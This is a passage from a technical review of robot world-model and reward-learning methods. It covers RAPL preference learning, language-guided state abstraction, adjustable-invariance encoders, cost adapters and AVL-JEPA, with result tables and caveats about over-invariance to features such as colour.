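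In a harder version, the simulated person wanted the arm to group rectangular blocks and leave the cubes alone, whatever their colours. RAPL succeeded about 65% of the time, so it could learn a preference about shape even when colour varied. But RAPL would need different rankings to learn from a person who wanted the red blocks. It trained only a final layer that compresses a frozen network's features into 32 numbers, so a second person could train another layer on the same features. Reusing the first person's layer for the second person could cause over-invariance to colour.

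All the policies in these simulations received true positions as input, and only the reward used images. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested a more realistic version with a physical arm and human rankings. The arm could already do three tasks, but often in ways the person disliked, such as gripping a cup by its inside. The researchers trained RAPL on 20 human rankings per task, used it to generate 200 more, and fine-tuned the arm's policy on those.

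The table shows the share of 15 test arrangements in which the person approved of the arm's behaviour. The direct reward models learned from human rankings to score images, without RAPL's frame matching. The last column shows policies fine-tuned on human rankings alone.

| Preferred behaviour | Before | RAPL, 20 rankings | Direct reward, 20 rankings | Direct reward, 60 rankings | 100 human rankings |
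|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the cup by its handle | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Hold the fork by its handle and place it gently | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Hold the bag of chips by its edge | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

With 15 arrangements, a difference of 0.1 is one or two trials, so RAPL's small lead on two tasks over a direct reward model trained on 100 human rankings may be chance. Its lead over a direct reward model trained on the same 20 rankings as RAPL is larger and appears in all three tasks. Needing fewer rankings also matters, because collecting 200 for one task took about a day.

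Rankings can show that a feature matters only if it varies among the videos. If every video shows a red block, no ranking can show that a blue one would be unacceptable. If blue blocks appear only in videos where the arm also puts them on the wrong side, the rankings can't separate the two faults.

### Words that name what matters

An instruction can specify which features of a goal image matter, which the image alone leaves open. For example, "Put the red block on the left, and ignore the tablecloth" identifies the block's color and position as relevant and the tablecloth as irrelevant. In language-guided state abstraction, a language model uses an instruction to select the parts of the scene that the task depends on. The system then hides the rest before it learns or plans.

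Luo and colleagues' re-rendered reward also relied on the objects named in an instruction. Hiding the other objects can keep distractors out while leaving the red block visible. A loss that only adds features to the latent state can't do this.

People's instructions leave out what they take for granted. Someone who asks for the red block on the left probably won't mention a glass of water beside the tray. If the system masks out the glass, it can't tell a tidy table from one where the arm has knocked the glass over. Kim and colleagues' mask for the running animal similarly left out the ground.

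The system also has to match the words to the right things in the image. CLIP often failed at this with colours, even though its image vectors recorded which object had which colour. A system that makes the same mistake when hiding objects may keep the blue block and remove the red one.

### Encoders with adjustable invariances

Different tasks can also share an encoder if its invariances are adjustable. In *Amortised Invariance Learning for Contrastive Self-Supervision*, Chavhan, Gouk and colleagues (2023) give the encoder a second input *i*, so the latent state becomes *f(s, i)*. Each number in *i* sets how the encoder responds to one kind of change to the image, where 1 means invariance and 0 means sensitivity.

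During training, the researchers pick a setting of *i* at random for each batch and apply only the augmentations it switches on. With five kinds of augmentation and at least two switched on, there are 2⁵ − 1 − 5 = 26 settings. For a new task, they freeze the encoder and use labelled examples to learn both *i* and a linear readout. Values between zero and one also work, although training uses only zeros and ones.

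The table compares MoCo, a standard contrastive encoder, with a version that has separate controls for spatial and appearance changes. The first three rows give R² as a percentage, and the others give accuracy.

| Task | Standard MoCo | Adjustable version |
|---|---|---|
| Facial landmarks, 300W | 85.5 | 90.0 |
| Facial landmarks, CelebA | 61.0 | 82.0 |
| Human pose | 58.7 | 65.2 |
| Bird species | 32.2 | 41.4 |
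| Objects in CIFAR-10 | 84.6 | 81.3 |
| Flower species | 82.4 | 81.3 |

The average over ten tasks rose from 67.8 to 72.7, although a few tasks got slightly worse. In related experiments with another contrastive method, the invariances learned for object recognition tasks were generally stronger than those learned for landmark and pose tasks. Ericsson and Gouk found the same conflict between their specialised models, but here a single encoder can serve both kinds of task.

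Learning the setting needn't take many more examples. Chavhan and colleagues prove a limit on the error for new examples, in which the term for choosing among |I| settings is proportional to

√(ln(|I|/δ) / 2n)

where *n* is the number of labelled examples and δ is the chance that the limit fails. If δ is 0.05, going from one setting to 32 increases this term by only 47%.

The impossibility proof for fixed encoders doesn't apply to adjustable invariance, because different settings of *i* can produce different latent distances for the two people with the same goal image. But Chavhan and colleagues tested classification and regression, not rewards for reaching goals. Their method also needs labels to choose *i*, and a single goal image doesn't supply enough. A person could set the controls by hand if the controls match what they care about.

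These augmentations change the colours of the whole image, so a control for colour affects the block and the tablecloth together. A person who wants a red block on any tablecloth needs an encoder that is sensitive to the block's colour but invariant to the tablecloth's. Making the encoder sensitive to colour again could therefore bring back the opposite error, in which a new tablecloth looks like failure.

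### Learning a cost from successful attempts

Another repair needs only a signal that says when an attempt has succeeded. Mylonas and Spyropoulos keep the encoder fixed and train a small adapter that transforms latent states before the planner compares them. Because later images in a successful attempt are usually closer to the goal, they train the adapter to reduce

max(0, m + c(later) − c(earlier))

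where *c* is the cost relative to the goal image. The loss is zero once the later image costs less than the earlier one by at least the margin *m*.

Ordinary latent distance works well near the goal, so the first attempts start there. The planner then uses the improved measure for attempts that start farther away, and the process repeats. The adapter for the two-room maze learned from 6,121 attempts, 5,721 of which succeeded. In a second, U-shaped maze, the number of successful trials rose from 41 to 48 out of 50.

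The adapter also worked to some extent when the researchers moved the wall and doorway in the two-room maze. In these new layouts, the adapted cost ordered pairs of positions correctly by path length 85.8% of the time, compared with 71.9% for the original cost.

Covering more complicated tasks could take many more attempts. If ten starting values per coordinate are enough, a task with one ball that has two coordinates needs 100 starting positions. A task with an arm and a block, which have four coordinates between them, needs 10,000.

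Like any change to the cost alone, this method can't restore a feature that the encoder has erased. It also depends on an accurate success signal. If the signal comes from an over-invariant measure that counts a misplaced block as a success, the adapter learns to give that wrong state a low cost. Colour is another problem because it doesn't change during an attempt, so comparing earlier and later images gives no information about whether the block should be red.

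### Invariance that preserves the effects of actions

Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AVL-JEPA*, try to make a world model less sensitive to appearance without losing what actions change. The method needs no human labels beyond the actions already in the recordings. It has two stages:

1. The researchers train LeWorldModel with an inverse-dynamics loss like that of Strohm and colleagues, using an extra network to identify the action.
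2. They freeze that network and continue training the world model. Some current images now have added noise, but the model still has to predict the latent state of the clean future image.

The first stage adds a safeguard against guessing the action from the current state alone. The extra network computes

r = φ(z, Δz) − φ(z, 0)

where z is the latent state and Δz is its change. If nothing changes, r is exactly zero, whatever the current state is.

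In the second stage, the encoder could produce matching representations of clean and noisy images by discarding information about both. The action loss discourages this because the frozen network must still identify the action.

The table shows average success without visual disturbances, in per cent, over ten evaluation seeds with 50 trials each.

| Training | TwoRoom | Push-T | Reacher | Cube |
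|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 88.4 | 96.0 | 86.4 | 73.2 |
| Action loss only | 92.8 | 95.5 | 82.4 | 69.1 |
| Noise training only | 85.2 | 91.6 | 84.0 | 72.4 |
| AVL-JEPA | 93.2 | 96.0 | 85.2 | 78.2 |

Noise training alone lowered average success on all four tasks, perhaps because the encoder discarded useful information along with the noise. Combining it with the action loss reversed most of this drop. But success varied between seeds, with standard deviations of up to 7.8 points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

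The gains were much larger under visual disturbances. When the current image had strong noise, success on Push-T rose from 15.3% with LeWorldModel to 81.5% with AVL-JEPA. When colour saturation was increased, it rose from 14.0% to 62.0%, even though noise was the only disturbance used in training.

Qiao and colleagues also measured how much the predicted changes differed between actions, relative to how much noise altered them. On Push-T, this ratio was 2.4 for LeWorldModel, 7.2 with the action loss alone and 19.2 for the combined method, AVL-JEPA. AVL-JEPA therefore did not simply make the model less sensitive to everything. On TwoRoom, the ratio rose only from 2.2 to 2.9.

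The resistance to changes in saturation is useful if colour is a distractor, but it could be a fault if the person wants the dark red block rather than the pale one. The tests don't distinguish these cases, because success in all four tasks depends only on positions and angles. The action loss doesn't preserve colour either, since an arm pushes a pale block in the same way as a dark one. None of these repairs trains the encoder to keep the shade unless the person says that it matters or supplies examples in which it varies.
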